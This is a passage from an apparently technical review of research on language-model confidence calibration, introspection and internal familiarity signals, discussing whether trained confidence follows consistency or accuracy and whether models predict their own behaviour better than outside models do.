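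On arithmetic, the same model's scores instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test topics were also new, but they closely resembled the training questions because they were other kinds of calculation. Yax and colleagues conclude that trained confidence follows accuracy on questions similar to those used to train it and consistency on less similar ones. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later, but only the first ability carried over to other subjects.

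A model can do well in training by relying on consistency alone. Suppose it gives one option a probability of 0.97 on a set of training questions, and that option is correct for 80% of them. For the other 20%, the correct option has a probability of 0.01. The model's average accuracy on the set is then $0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01$, or about 0.78. If it detects only how concentrated its answers are, it can minimise its squared error by predicting 0.78 for every question, which is far too high for the questions where its favoured option is wrong. To do better, it needs to learn which questions produce those errors, for example that it usually gets a certain kind of multiplication wrong. Such a rule would be little help with medicine.

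"Near" and "far" in this study refer to distance from the questions used for confidence training. Yax and colleagues did not count how much of the original training data covered each question, so the result doesn't directly compare dense and sparse subjects. It does suggest that when a model knows nothing about a subject, its probabilities should often be spread out, and a trained score that follows consistency would be low. If the model has learned a strong but wrong association, such as Obama with Chicago, its probabilities are concentrated and the score would be high. Cheang and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained LLaMA to refuse.

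The training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions. Each one works as a detector for the original model. The study doesn't show that a single model can both answer and report its confidence equally well.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

A model could predict its own accuracy by detecting something about its internal state, or just by recognising questions that most models get wrong. Studies of introspection try to separate these two explanations by testing whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information could.

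*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave on tests. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description of the test, 0.19 when they saw their own measured history and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted their behaviour better than they did from the same history (0.28). The models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's.

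The study measured general behaviour, not confidence in facts, so it doesn't rule out special access to a familiarity signal. But the same comparison would be useful for confidence. If a second model could predict Qwen's accuracy from the question alone as well as Qwen's trained score does, that score would not be evidence that Qwen had detected anything about its own state.

Asking a model whether it will be right also tests two abilities at once, because the model has to predict its answer and judge whether that answer is true. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes the second part by including the correct answer in the prompt and asking the model to estimate how often its own answer to the original question would match. One question describes a straight man trying on clothes for a long time while a gay man stands and watches, and asks which of them was uninterested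 in fashion. The answer key lists the gay man, but a model chose "Not enough information" in all five samples. Its accuracy was zero, so a high estimate would show that it had failed to predict its own behaviour, regardless of its knowledge about the question.

### When two cases "feel identical"

Gemma 2's features differ between known and unknown names across several kinds of subject, and changing these features changes how often the model refuses. So for names, remembered and invented details don't "feel identical" to Gemma 2 in the testable sense, which would require that no difference in internal state between the two affects what the model does or says. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests the same.

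After Cheang and colleagues' refusal training, LLaMA declined questions that had produced errors from strong associations about as often as questions it had answered correctly. Its refusals therefore did not distinguish the two, although its hidden states still differed slightly. Nobody has shown whether that difference affects anything else the model writes.

It is unknown whether Bielik uses its familiarity signal. The signal has almost no visible effect on refusals, but it might make answers about obscure people vaguer or shorter, and no one has altered it to check. It is also unknown whether the classical Chinese model uses its signal. That model assigned lower probability to fabricated events but did not express more doubt about unfamiliar questions.

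None of these experiments connects all the steps from training text to behaviour. To do that, researchers could plant invented facts in the training text a set number of times, as Lu and Zhang did. They could then find an internal direction that separates facts the model saw twice from those it saw 200 times. If shifting the hidden states along that direction changed how often the model abstained or how much confidence it stated, the model would be using a signal that came from how often it had seen a fact in training.
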